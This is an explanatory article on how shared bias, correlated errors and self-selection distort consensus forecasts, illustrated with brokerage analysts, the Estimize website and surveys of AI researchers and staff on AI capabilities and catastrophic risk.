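# Bias in consensus forecasts drawn from insiders and self-selected contributors

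## Consensus forecasts and why averaging does not remove every error

A consensus forecast is the mean or median of several people's forecasts of the same quantity or event. Investors average analysts' forecasts of a company's profits, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia collects forecasts of economic indicators from a panel of professionals, and some artificial intelligence developers pool their own employees' judgements of what a new model can do. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it had asked sixteen of its technical staff whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher at the company, given three months of better tooling. A model that could do so would have crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer has said it needs stronger safeguards or a fuller risk assessment. After going back to five people who had first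 answered differently, Anthropic counted none of the sixteen as believing that the model could do this. It relied mainly on that result in its decision about the threshold.

Zero out of sixteen is a simple consensus forecast, the mean of the answers when each yes is scored as 1 and each no as 0. The usual reason for trusting such a figure is that people's mistakes cancel out. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, trace this argument to Francis Galton in 1907. They report his conditions that the individual judgements be largely unbiased and independent of one another, and a panel of employees may well meet neither.

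### Insiders, selection and guidance

An insider is a forecaster who works for, is paid by or otherwise depends on the organisation whose results or risks are being forecast. An independent expert also has relevant knowledge, but her income, access and standing do not depend on that organisation.

Selection bias arises when the people who contribute differ systematically from those who could have contributed. If the employees who answer a survey are mostly the ones who like the product, their average describes them and not the staff as a whole. Guidance bias arises when contributors share slanted guidance, where guidance means anything the organisation tells forecasters that moves their estimates, from a published target to the wording of a survey. The two biases need different remedies. Drawing respondents by lot from the whole payroll, and getting them all to answer, would remove the selection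 bias among staff but not the guidance bias, because everyone on the payroll has heard the same things from management. Neutral wording would remove the guidance bias but leave the selection bias.

Sixteen honest forecasters can still produce a biased average, because neither insider bias nor self-selection bias requires anyone to lie. A forecaster who believes 10 percent and writes 1 percent is being dishonest, and so is a company that alters the tally. Penalties for false statements address that kind of misconduct, but they don't correct the bias of a panel whose members all report what they believe.

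### The error of an average

Suppose that n people forecast the same number. Each forecast equals the truth, plus a bias b that everyone shares, plus an individual error that averages out to zero over many questions and has variance s². Let r be the correlation between the individual errors of any two people. The expected squared error of their average is then

b² + s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

The mean of n copies of b is b, so averaging leaves the first term unchanged. The variance of an average of n errors is the sum of n terms of size s² and n(n − 1) terms of size rs², all divided by n², which simplifies to the bracket above. *DICE* (2021), a paper on combining neural networks, reproduces the general version from Ueda and Nakano (1996), in which members may differ in bias and variance.

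The b² term is the error from a bias that the whole panel shares across questions. The s²r term comes from mistakes that people tend to make together on a particular question, for instance because they all read the same faulty test report. Only the s²(1 − r)/n term, which comes from errors particular to each person, shrinks as the panel grows.

With sixteen people and r = 0.3, the bracket comes to 0.3 + 0.7/16, or about 0.34. Sixteen independent people would have brought it down to 0.06. One can also ask how many independent forecasters would have done as well on variance as these sixteen. The answer is the effective number of forecasts:

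n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

which here is 16/5.5, or about 2.9. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out this equivalence and remarked on how low the upper bounds tend to be. However large n becomes, the effective number never passes 1/r, which at r = 0.3 is about 3.3.

A hypothetical example shows how these components add up. Suppose staff forecasting a project's finish date share an optimistic bias of five weeks (b² = 25), and their individual errors have a standard deviation of ten weeks (s² = 100), again with r = 0.3.

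| Forecasters | Effective number | Bias term | Variance term | Expected squared error | Typical error (square root), weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 25 | 100.0 | 125.0 | 11.2 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 25 | 47.5 | 72.5 | 8.5 |
| 16 | 2.9 | 25 | 34.4 | 59.4 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 25 | 30.7 | 55.7 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 25 | 30.1 | 55.1 | 7.4 |

Going from one forecaster to four reduces the typical error considerably, but going from sixteen to a thousand reduces it by only about two days. Without the shared bias and the correlation between forecasters' errors, sixteen people would have had a typical error of two and a half weeks.

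This problem is hard to detect from the answers alone, because their spread around their own mean reflects only the private part of the variance, s²(1 − r), which is 70 in the example. A reader who applies the textbook formula for the standard error gets √(70/16), or about 2.1 weeks, when the typical error is 7.7 weeks. A higher r makes this underestimate worse, because the answers are then closer together.

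Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested the averaging argument on language models, collecting 2.51 million answers. They gave estimation questions to fifteen models, in teams of up to thirty copies of the same model. A team of thirty typically had an error 1.7 percent lower than a single copy's, whereas unbiased and independent answers would have lowered it by 74 to 79 percent. When the copies debated one another for three rounds, the spread of answers within a team fell by 93 percent, but their shared error hardly changed. Thirty copies of one model are an extreme case, and the effect would probably not be the same size among sixteen colleagues, but the experiment shows that a group can come much closer to agreement with little gain in accuracy.

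Correlations well above 0.3 are common among people. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite correlations of 0.82 to 0.96 for economic modelling and 0.76 to 0.79 for medicine. They also describe thirteen insiders, managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine, who used the same five pieces of information to forecast how many pages the magazine would sell in a year. Their forecasts correlated at 0.60 on average. If their errors correlated as strongly, the thirteen were equivalent to about 1.6 independent forecasters. This estimate is rough because forecasts also correlate when they follow the same truth, so the errors may have been less correlated than the forecasts.

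The benefit of averaging varies a lot in practice. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022), which uses the Philadelphia survey, reports a mean relative error of around 20 percent for the combined forecast and 22 percent for a panellist picked at random. The gain was larger in a 2022 tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The 169 participants, who answered questions about threats to humanity, were either experts in the relevant fields or "superforecasters", people with a strong record on short-range questions. On the 38 questions with known outcomes so far, the median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation.

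Even a large gain from averaging is no evidence that the shared bias, b, is small. When everyone has the same b, b² adds equally to the expected squared error of the average and of a randomly chosen member. Averaging can only reduce the variance, so the average has the smaller expected error for any value of b. Davis-Stober and colleagues define a wise crowd as one that beats a member drawn at random. They re-analysed a sports-betting experiment in which the researchers had manipulated the information given to participants to increase their bias. The crowd still met this definition, although it was not particularly accurate. Their model also implies that the best person to add to a panel is the one whose judgements differ most from the others', and that this person may be worth adding even if less skilled than the alternative.

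### What a gap between insiders and outsiders can show

Suppose that a company's own engineers put the chance of a serious failure at 5 percent on average and independent experts put it at 20 percent. Each average equals the truth plus that group's bias plus some noise, so subtracting one from the other cancels the truth. Apart from noise, the fifteen-point gap is therefore the difference between the two groups' biases. The engineers may be fifteen points too low, the experts may be fifteen points too high, or both may be wrong by other amounts that leave the same gap.

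Insiders may know more than independent experts because they have seen test results, repair logs and near misses that nobody outside has seen. The independent experts may also have selected themselves, perhaps because the product already worried them. A weak method can also still produce a correct answer. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic's evidence, including the staff survey, inadequate to establish that the risk in question was very low, but agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low.

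When two groups of forecasters disagree, the outcome can show which group was further off, which their forecasts alone cannot. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance and domain experts an 8.6 percent chance to the result that occurred at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across that question and three language-model benchmarks, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent and the superforecasters 9.7 percent. Both groups underestimated progress, but the experts, who were closer to the field, did so by less. The tournament grouped people by expertise, not employer, so this is not a test of insiders, and the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions.

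One outcome is seldom enough to identify a lasting bias, because on a single question the bias looks exactly like a mistake that the panel happened to share that time. Only repeated cases can distinguish the two. In the example of the late project, the error of the sixteen-person average varies around b with a variance of 34.4. It would take about six finished projects for the average error to be two standard errors from zero, assuming the errors on different projects are unrelated.

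A randomised comparison does not need outcomes, but it answers a narrower question. An organiser shows the company's guidance to a random half of the forecasters and withholds it from the others. Because the halves are otherwise alike, apart from some noise, the gap between their averages measures how far the guidance moved the estimates. It does not show whether the guidance moved them away from the truth, since guidance can contain real information. If the organiser varies only something uninformative, such as the title of the questionnaire, then any shift is an error in at least one of the halves.

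Rare catastrophes seldom provide this evidence. Suppose insiders put the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.1 percent and outsiders put it at 1 percent. The probability of twenty years without a disaster is 98 percent if the insiders are right and 82 percent if the outsiders are, so such a period favours the insiders by only 1.2 to 1. It would take about 330 years without a disaster to favour them by 20 to 1. A single disaster would shift the odds tenfold towards the outsiders, but that evidence would come too late to be of much use. Forecasts are also hard to test repeatedly, because the technology changes between versions and a high forecast may lead people to take precautions that prevent the event.

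A record on easier questions cannot simply substitute for the missing record on long-run risks. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the tournament participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-run risks to humanity and found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant. Individual participants also failed to beat a rule that always predicts no change. This was partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur, and such a rule can score very well on those questions.

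A developer could randomise the wording of its next staff questionnaire without waiting for a disaster, but sixteen respondents would be too few. With the spread assumed in the project example, the difference between two groups of eight has a standard error of about four weeks, nearly as large as the five-week bias.

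## How the choice to contribute shifts an average

Selection can bias a panel's average before anyone on it writes down a forecast, and it happens in several stages. The people who could forecast a company's profits, for example, include analysts, fund managers, suppliers and former employees. A data vendor typically invites only the analysts at brokerage firms, who publish forecasts for their firms' clients. Some of those analysts never cover the company, and others stop covering it. Finally, the vendor decides which forecasts to count. I/B/E/S, a large database of brokerage forecasts, claims to remove estimates that are out of date or that use a different accounting basis from the majority's, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Optimistic Earnings Forecasts Are Kept in Check*.

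At any of these stages, losing even a few candidates from one end of the range of forecasts can bias the average, while losing half of them at random only makes it noisier. Concerns about surveys on AI risk usually focus on who answers, and a published response rate covers only that stage. Even if everyone answers, the survey may have gone to a lopsided list.

### The size of the shift

Suppose that forecasters' views follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the lowest fraction p of them stay silent. The average of the rest is

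μ + σφ(z)/(1 − p)

Here z is the point on the standard normal curve with a fraction p of the area below it, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at that point. Integrating xφ(x) from z upwards gives φ(z), and dividing by the share of people who remain gives the formula. If the lowest 30 percent drop out, z is −0.524 and φ(z) is 0.348, so the average rises by 0.348/0.7, or about 0.50 standard deviations.

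| Lowest views missing | Rise in mean (in σ) | Rise in median (in σ) | Standard deviation of the rest (in σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 1.16 | 1.04 | 0.51 |

In a hypothetical group of a hundred analysts, estimates of a company's earnings per share average $1.00, with a standard deviation of 10 cents. If the thirty analysts with the lowest estimates don't contribute, the other seventy estimates average about $1.05. The median is slightly less affected, rising to $1.04. The remaining estimates are also closer together, so the textbook standard error of their mean is less than one cent, even though omitting the lowest estimates raised the mean by five cents.

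These are worst cases for a normal distribution, because everyone missing comes from the bottom. They also show why a very high response rate limits the bias from non-response. If only 5 percent are missing, their absence cannot move the mean by much more than a tenth of a standard deviation.

### Analysts who drop companies they dislike

Brokerage analysts have some choice over which companies they cover. In *Self-selection and analyst coverage*, McNichols and O'Brien (1997) examined whether that choice depends on how favourably analysts view a company. Sun and Liu (2010) reused the data in *Analysts' decision on initiating or discontinuing coverage and future firm performance*. According to their account, McNichols and O'Brien used a commercial database covering July 1987 to December 1994 and drew 541 analysts at random from the 1,832 who met their requirements for length of record and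 coverage. Removing redundant entries left 523 analysts and 3,774 stocks.

The database marked the stocks that analysts dropped but not the start of coverage. McNichols and O'Brien therefore treated a stock as newly added only if it first appeared more than six months after the analyst did, since an analyst new to the database may have already followed her first listed stocks for years. They compared the first rating on each added stock, and the last rating on each dropped one, with ratings on stocks that analysts continued to cover.

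| Rating | Newly added | Continuing, compared with added | Later dropped | Continuing, compared with dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | 43.8% | 23.7% | 22.6% | 30.6% |
| Buy | 24.9% | 25.5% | 17.0% | 26.3% |
| Hold | 28.9% | 41.2% | 49.7% | 35.3% |
| Sell or strong sell | 2.4% | 9.6% | 10.7% | 7.8% |
| Number of ratings | 4,008 | 7,065 | 3,663 | 7,065 |

On a five-point scale, analysts rated stocks they added half a point more favourably than stocks they continued to cover, and stocks they dropped about a third of a point less favourably. They hardly ever began coverage with advice to sell. The comparison used two groups of continuing ratings, those that followed an earlier rating by the same analyst and those that preceded a later one.

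Analysts have commercial reasons for this. *The Trouble with Good News* (1997), Stanford Graduate School of Business's summary of the research, explains that any investor might act on advice to buy a stock, but mainly those who already own it will act on advice to sell. Company managers also give analysts information and are potential clients for the brokerage's investment bank, so a brokerage analyst depends on the company and is to that extent an insider. *Analysts' Selective Coverage and Subsequent Performance of Newly Public Firms* (Das, Guo and Zhang, 2005) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Merrill Lynch missed out on Enron's investment banking business after its analyst gave the shares a neutral rating.

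The consensus rises when a pessimistic analyst stops contributing forecasts. Suppose five analysts expect earnings of $0.80, $0.95, $1.00, $1.05 and $1.20, which average $1.00. If the first analyst drops the company, the average becomes $1.05, although nobody has become more optimistic. If she had stayed and cut her forecast further, the average would have fallen. Delaying a cut also keeps the average higher until the analyst publishes it. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports a median interval of 98 days between upgrades and 127 days between downgrades.

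The distortion should be largest for companies in trouble. If analysts publish only when their estimate is above some minimum, nearly everyone publishes on a company whose true prospects are far above it, and the average is about right. When the true prospects are exactly at the minimum, half the analysts stay silent and the average of the others is too high by 0.8 times the standard deviation of the estimates. The distortion therefore also grows as analysts disagree more.

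The ratings alone aren't enough to show that this happened, because analysts may have been good at choosing companies. Sun and Liu compared return on equity, a year's profit as a percentage of the shareholders' capital, in the first financial year to end after the analyst's decision. The median added stock beat its industry's median by 6.0 percentage points, against 4.4 for continuing stocks. The median dropped stock beat it by 3.2 points, against 5.1 for the comparison group. The analysts' preferences therefore contained real information. An analyst who covers only good companies need not be too optimistic about any of them, and if every analyst dropped a bad company at once, it would have no consensus to bias. The consensus for a company is biased upward when analysts disagree about it and the lower estimates are missing.

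Comparing stocks with the same rating comes closer to showing that bad news is missing. Among stocks rated "hold", those that analysts then dropped went on to beat their industry by a median of 2.5 points, compared with 4.4 for those they kept. Sun and Liu found gaps in the same direction for every rating except "strong sell". Some analysts apparently dropped stocks without publishing all the bad news they had. Others may have missed bad news, since analysts tend to put less work into a stock shortly before dropping it.

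*Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007) distinguishes a selection hypothesis, in which analysts pick their favourites and sincerely expect too much of them, from a conflict-of-interest hypothesis, in which they distort their views for profit. According to Das and colleagues, McNichols and O'Brien found no evidence that analysts inflated their first ratings to win favour with management.

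Missing forecasts can carry information that an average of the published ones leaves out. Das and colleagues took 4,082 companies that first sold shares to the public between 1986 and 2000 and counted the analysts who issued forecasts for each in its first six months. They predicted that count from the company's size, its underwriters and other known influences, and used the difference between the actual and predicted counts as a measure of what analysts privately thought. From the seventh to the forty-second month after the sale, the shares of companies with unexpectedly few analysts returned 8.0 percent a year less than matched portfolios, while those with unexpectedly many returned 0.7 percent a year more.

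Hayes and Levine (2000), in *An Approach to Adjusting Analysts' Consensus Forecasts for Selection Bias*, assumed that published earnings forecasts were the visible part of a normal distribution. They estimated the mean of the whole distribution by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the distribution that makes the observed forecasts most probable. Their corrected figures were more accurate and less biased than the ordinary mean or median, which supports the idea that low earnings forecasts were missing, as well as low ratings. But the correction depends on the assumption that analysts' views are normally distributed. If those views are naturally skewed, a complete set of forecasts can look like one with its lower end cut off, and the method will then adjust for missing forecasts when none are missing.

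### An open website with less bias

Estimize, a website founded in 2011, lets anyone forecast company earnings. Its contributors include professional analysts, private investors and students, all of whom chose to take part. If self-selection always produced a large bias, the site's forecasts should have one.

Jame, Johnston and colleagues (2016), in *The Value of Crowdsourced Earnings Forecasts*, obtained 51,012 quarterly forecasts that 3,255 people had submitted to Estimize on 1,874 firms in 2012 and 2013. They discarded 1,090 that Estimize had flagged as unreliable, along with duplicates and forecasts made outside the ninety days before results. To compare the rest with forecasts from the brokerage analysts in I/B/E/S, they kept only cases where both sources covered the firm and agreed on its actual earnings, which left 37,031 forecasts on 1,601 firms.

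In the table below, relative error is the size of a forecast's error compared with the average for the same company and quarter, so lower is better. Bias is the forecast minus actual earnings, as a percentage of the share price.

| Days before results | Relative error, Estimize | Relative error, brokerage | Bias, Estimize | Bias, brokerage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30–90 | +21% | +11% | 0.00 | −0.08 |
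| 10–29 | 0% | −1% | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| 5–9 | −2% | −7% | −0.03 | −0.09 |
| 1–4 | −9% | −5% | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| 0 | −7% | −15% | −0.03 | −0.09 |

Individual Estimize contributors were less accurate than brokerage analysts a month or more ahead. At shorter horizons, none of the accuracy differences is significant at the 5 percent level. The contributors were significantly less biased at all five horizons. On a $50 share, a bias of −0.08 means a forecast 4 cents too low, and −0.03 means 1.5 cents too low. The contributors' forecasts were least accurate at the longest horizon but had no measurable bias there, because large errors in opposite directions cancel out in the bias but not in the average size of the error.

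Both groups forecast too low, whereas the average would be too high if pessimists stayed silent. Jame and colleagues attribute the brokerage analysts' larger shortfall to their incentive to issue forecasts that companies can easily beat. Brokerage forecasts made more than thirty days ahead were too high by an average of 0.24 percent of the share price between 1984 and 2001, but too low by 0.07 percent between 2002 and 2014. The comparison with Estimize therefore does not measure how much bias selective coverage causes. It does show that thousands of volunteers can decide whether to contribute and which companies to cover without introducing much average bias.

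Stanimir Markov, who co-wrote the paper, gives a reason in *Is Crowdsourced Investment Research Here to Stay?*, an article from his business school, SMU Cox. He argues that the contributors do not have to worry about offending a company's management or upsetting colleagues in investment banking.

Adding the volunteers' forecasts to the professionals' also improved the consensus. The combined average was more accurate than the brokerage average in 60 percent of cases thirty days before results, and in 64 percent one day before. When Jame and colleagues first corrected the brokerage forecasts for their usual bias, those figures fell to 56 and 59 percent. So much of the gain came from offsetting a known bias, and the rest came from the volunteers having more recent information and making different errors from the professionals.

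This is a favourable test for Estimize. Its contributors preferred large, heavily traded companies, which have plenty of public information about them. They typically forecast two days before results, when they could already consult the brokerage forecasts. They could also see one another's estimates until a later experiment on the site hid the consensus from some of them.

### When self-selection distorts

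The difference between the two cases lies in why people contributed. For any group, whatever the shape of its distribution,

average of contributors − average of everyone = cov(C, e)/share who contribute

where C is 1 for someone who contributes and 0 for someone who doesn't, e is the error in that person's forecast, and cov is the covariance, which is positive if contributors' errors tend to be higher than other people's. Since everyone is forecasting the same quantity, subtracting the truth from each forecast leaves the covariance unchanged. Self-selection therefore shifts the average when the reason for contributing is correlated with the forecast error, and only then.

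An analyst who covers a company because she thinks well of it may think well of it because she overestimates it, so her reason for contributing is related to her error. Students who join Estimize to practise forecasting, and professionals who join to compete or win recognition, have reasons unrelated to whether their forecasts for a particular company are too high or too low. But some investors may publish forecasts to move the price of shares they own, and their reason does depend on the direction of the forecast. The small average bias suggests that such investors were few or that their errors offset one another, though we can't tell from it which. On a single popular stock, enthusiastic owners might still outnumber everyone else.

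Willingness to contribute is usually only partly correlated with the forecast error. Nearly 40 percent of the stocks that analysts dropped had a final rating of "buy" or "strong buy", so pessimism cannot have been the only reason for leaving. If willingness is also normally distributed and has a correlation of ρ with the forecast error, the shift in the truncation formula is multiplied by ρ. With ρ = 0.3, losing the least willing 30 percent moves the average by 0.15 standard deviations instead of 0.50.

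Selection can also make a panel better. People who contribute because they know a company well tend to have smaller errors, which lowers the variance without pushing the average up or down. Turnover also improves the average when less accurate analysts leave, and Das and colleagues cite earlier evidence that these analysts are more likely than their peers to leave their posts.

### Selection through hiring and resignation

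The results of a staff survey may reflect selection even if everyone answers, because people chose whether to apply and whether to stay, and the employer chose whom to hire.

Suppose qualified engineers' estimates of the danger posed by a company's product are normally distributed. The most worried 20 percent refuse to work there, and a tenth of those who join, again the most worried, later resign. The remaining staff are the lower 72 percent of the original distribution, and their average estimate is 0.47 standard deviations below the profession's. Even if all of them answered a survey, this gap would remain the same.

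Selection can also raise a group's average estimate of risk. Some engineers may join a company because they think its product is dangerous and want to make it safer, while those who see little danger find the work no more attractive than any other job. The direction of the bias can differ between questions put to the same people. An AI developer may attract applicants who expect the technology to advance quickly, since those who think it is a dead end have less reason to apply. If the people most worried about accidents also tend to leave, the remaining staff will give higher estimates of future capabilities, and lower estimates of risk, than the profession as a whole. Adjusting all their answers in the same direction would then make either the capability estimates or the risk estimates less accurate.

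The profession's average may be the one that is wrong, as with any gap between insiders and outsiders. The stocks that analysts chose later earned more, and the domain experts in the 2022 tournament were less wrong about AI progress than the superforecasters. Belief in a technology may draw people into a field and also be correct, in which case a survey of the people who stayed away would be more misleading than a survey of those who joined.

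Resignations can also distort the average when a company repeats its survey. If ten employees out of a hundred put the chance of a serious failure at 40 percent and the other ninety put it at 5 percent, the average is 8.5 percent. If the ten resign, the next survey gives 5 percent. Management could mistake the drop for growing confidence, although no one has changed their mind and the product is the same. Comparing only the people who answered both times would reveal the mistake, since their average was 5 percent in each survey.

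## Who answers surveys about catastrophic risk from AI

AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, emailed 19,874 addresses in December 2024 belonging to people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. It released the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the survey, 2,052 people replied, about 10 percent. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 replies after removing people it had invited by mistake.

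One question asked how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean answer was 18.3 percent and the median was 10 percent. Some respondents answered one of two close variants instead, and the mean of all 1,489 answers was 18.2 percent. Fifty-one percent of the respondents put the probability at 10 percent or more, and about a quarter put it at 25 percent or more.

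The mean of everyone invited is a weighted average of the respondents' mean and the mean that the non-respondents would have given. Subtracting it from the respondents' mean gives the error due to non-response:

respondents' mean − true mean = (1 − response rate) × (respondents' mean − non-respondents' mean)

The "true mean" is the average belief of everyone invited, which may itself be wrong about the risk. If 10 percent respond, with an average estimate of 18 percent, and the others would have averaged 8 percent, the true mean is 9 percent. The survey's average would be nine points too high.

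| Response rate | Error from a 2-point gap | Error from a 5-point gap | Error from a 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| 15% | 1.7 | 4.3 | 8.5 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

When few people respond to a survey, nearly the whole difference between the views of respondents and nonrespondents shows up as bias in the result. Raising the response rate from 10 to 15 percent barely reduces that bias. The size of the difference matters much more, and the answers don't directly measure it.

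Even quite strong selection would not overturn the finding that a sizeable minority of researchers consider the risk substantial. Suppose that researchers who put the risk at 10 percent or more were twice as likely to reply as the rest, with response rates of about 15 and 7.5 percent. They would then make up 34 percent of everyone invited, compared with 51 percent of those who replied. If they were three times as likely to reply, they would make up 26 percent of everyone invited.

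The median of 10 percent is much more fragile. The pooled median of the 1,489 answers would have dropped below 10 if a few dozen of the more worried respondents had not replied. In the previous survey, in 2023, the main version of the question had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, so the median doubled while the mean rose by only about two points. The doubling probably exaggerates how much opinion changed, since people favour round numbers and a small shift can move the median from 5 to 10.

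### Checks on who replied

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, summarised the 2023 results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). A commenter objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. Grace addresses this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, mostly with evidence from 2023, when the methods were very similar. That year AI Impacts received 2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15 percent.

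The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts paid respondents, typically $50, and sent repeated reminders. Around 15 percent of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and 95 percent of those who answered at least one reached the end. Few people can therefore have quit because a question about extinction put them off. But these figures also imply that more than four-fifths of those invited never looked at a question, and the low drop-out rate is only indirect evidence about those people.

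Grace's best evidence against the charge that worried people inflated the result is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5 percent. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because it alarms them. However, this check can't detect whether the survey missed researchers who deleted the email because they think such speculation is worthless.

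In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined its survey a link where they could explain why. Only twelve did, and two of them said one of their reasons was to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as advocacy for slowing AI down. Grace inferred from an informal poll that objections related to people's opinions might account for 10 percent of non-respondents, though she thinks this unlikely. Suppose that they do account for 10 percent, that all of these objectors would have answered zero, and that the other non-respondents would have matched the respondents' mean of 18.2 percent. The non-respondents' mean would then be 16.4 percent, and the survey's mean would be only 1.6 points too high. A large error would require many more people whose failure to respond was related to their views.

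Grace acknowledges that specialists in AI safety were probably more likely to reply. She uses the 10.3 percent of respondents who had thought about the subject "a great deal" as a rough upper limit on the specialists' share. A group that small would distort the median less than the mean. If a tenth of the 2024 respondents were specialists whose estimates averaged 50 percent, and specialists make up only 2 percent of the field, correcting their share would lower the mean from 18.2 to about 15.4 percent.

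Some differences in response rates tend to lower the survey's estimates of risk. In 2023, people who had been undergraduates in Asia responded at 84 percent of the overall rate, and those who responded gave higher median probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Women responded at 66 percent of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they were only about a tenth of those invited.

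Grace reports that the median was at least 5 percent in both industry and academia in 2023. That comparison is weak evidence about the companies building the most advanced models, because "industry" includes many other employers. Portfolio reports that the survey team expects researchers at those companies to be under-represented, because the survey invited only people who had published at certain venues, and the companies publish there less and less.

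The direction of this error is unclear. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of Anthropic staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of American adults. Staff at AI companies may therefore expect faster progress than researchers elsewhere, but this doesn't show how they rate the risk.

A sample that represents the whole field may also include many people who know little about AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) presents a survey in which many AI experts had little exposure to the central concepts of AI safety. A panel selected for interest in the subject may know more. In the AI Impacts survey, respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents. That difference could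 reflect knowledge, or people who were already worried may have chosen to read about it.

### Panels recruited in other ways

People who attend an event because of its topic can give very different answers from researchers in the field. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, using nearly the same question as AI Impacts. Before the event began, the audience's mean answer was 50.5 percent, about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. Self-selection is a likely reason, but the audience was also a different population, chose from ranges instead of writing a number, answered more than two years later, and was asked to assume that AI development would continue unimpeded.

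Experts can select themselves too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasoning and may revise their answers. The 272 participants came through four recruitment channels, including self-nomination. Of the 826 invitees the researchers could track, 163 (20 percent) completed the study. The researchers cannot calculate a response rate for people who nominated themselves, because nobody has a list of everyone who might have come forward.

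These experts gave a mean probability of 21.5 percent (95 percent confidence interval 16.9 to 26.4 percent) that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe between late 2025 and late 2030 if organisations and governments took no additional precautions against AI risks. The interval accounts for chance variation among the 272 experts but not for how they came to take part.

The two surveys asked about very different events, although the 21.5 percent is close to AI Impacts' 18 percent. Saeri and colleagues counted as a catastrophe more than a million deaths (about one person in eight thousand), more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy. An expert could consider such a catastrophe fairly likely within five years and human extinction almost impossible.

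The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks in the study a probability of at least 10 percent. Adding these probabilities would give an impossible total of at least 180 percent. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), a press release about the study, says the researchers warned against combining the figures because the categories overlap and the risks are not independent.

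The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the research and reviewed its design. Two of the bank's employees joined the panel, according to IDM, an Australian publication. Even changing both their answers from zero to 100 percent would have moved the mean by less than one percentage point. Self-nomination could matter much more because it may have affected more of the panel.

Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 percent, according to Saeri and colleagues. The tournament's superforecasters expected less AI progress than its experts did. But in the institute's 2026 *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030.

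| Group | Outcome | Horizon | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' published researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None in the main version | Mean 18.3%, median 10% |
| Harvard event audience | Nearly the same | None stated | Mean 50.5% |
| Delphi panel, late 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | Five years | Mean 21.5% for the highest-rated risk |
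| Tournament participants, 2022 | Human extinction from AI | This century | About 3% |

Selection can't explain all the differences between these rows, because the questions also vary in outcome and time horizon. Isolating its effect would require asking each group the same question at the same time.

### Wording and horizon

AI Impacts assigns its three versions of the extinction question at random, so differences between the answers to them are not due to who replied. One version asks about humans' inability to control advanced AI, and another adds "within the next 100 years" (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Every respondent also received a fourth question, about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, with human extinction as an example. In 2023, the median answer was 5 percent for three of these four questions and 10 percent for the other. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022)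 describes a different team's 2019 survey, which found a median of 2 percent for an extremely bad outcome from human-level machine intelligence.

The form of the answer can change the results far more than non-response can. Grace's FAQ describes an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) in which people first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. When they had to answer in the form "1 in X", their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower. A reduction of that size would turn 5 percent into about 1 in 20 million. Even if every non-respondent to the 2024 survey had answered zero, the mean would have fallen only tenfold, to 1.8 percent.

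Grace doubts that the effect is usually that large, because she knows of only one experiment that found it. She also points out that someone who means one in a million but feels obliged to write a whole number would naturally write 0 or 1 percent, not 5. The experiment doesn't show which format produces more accurate forecasts, but the difference between their results is a reason to distrust both.

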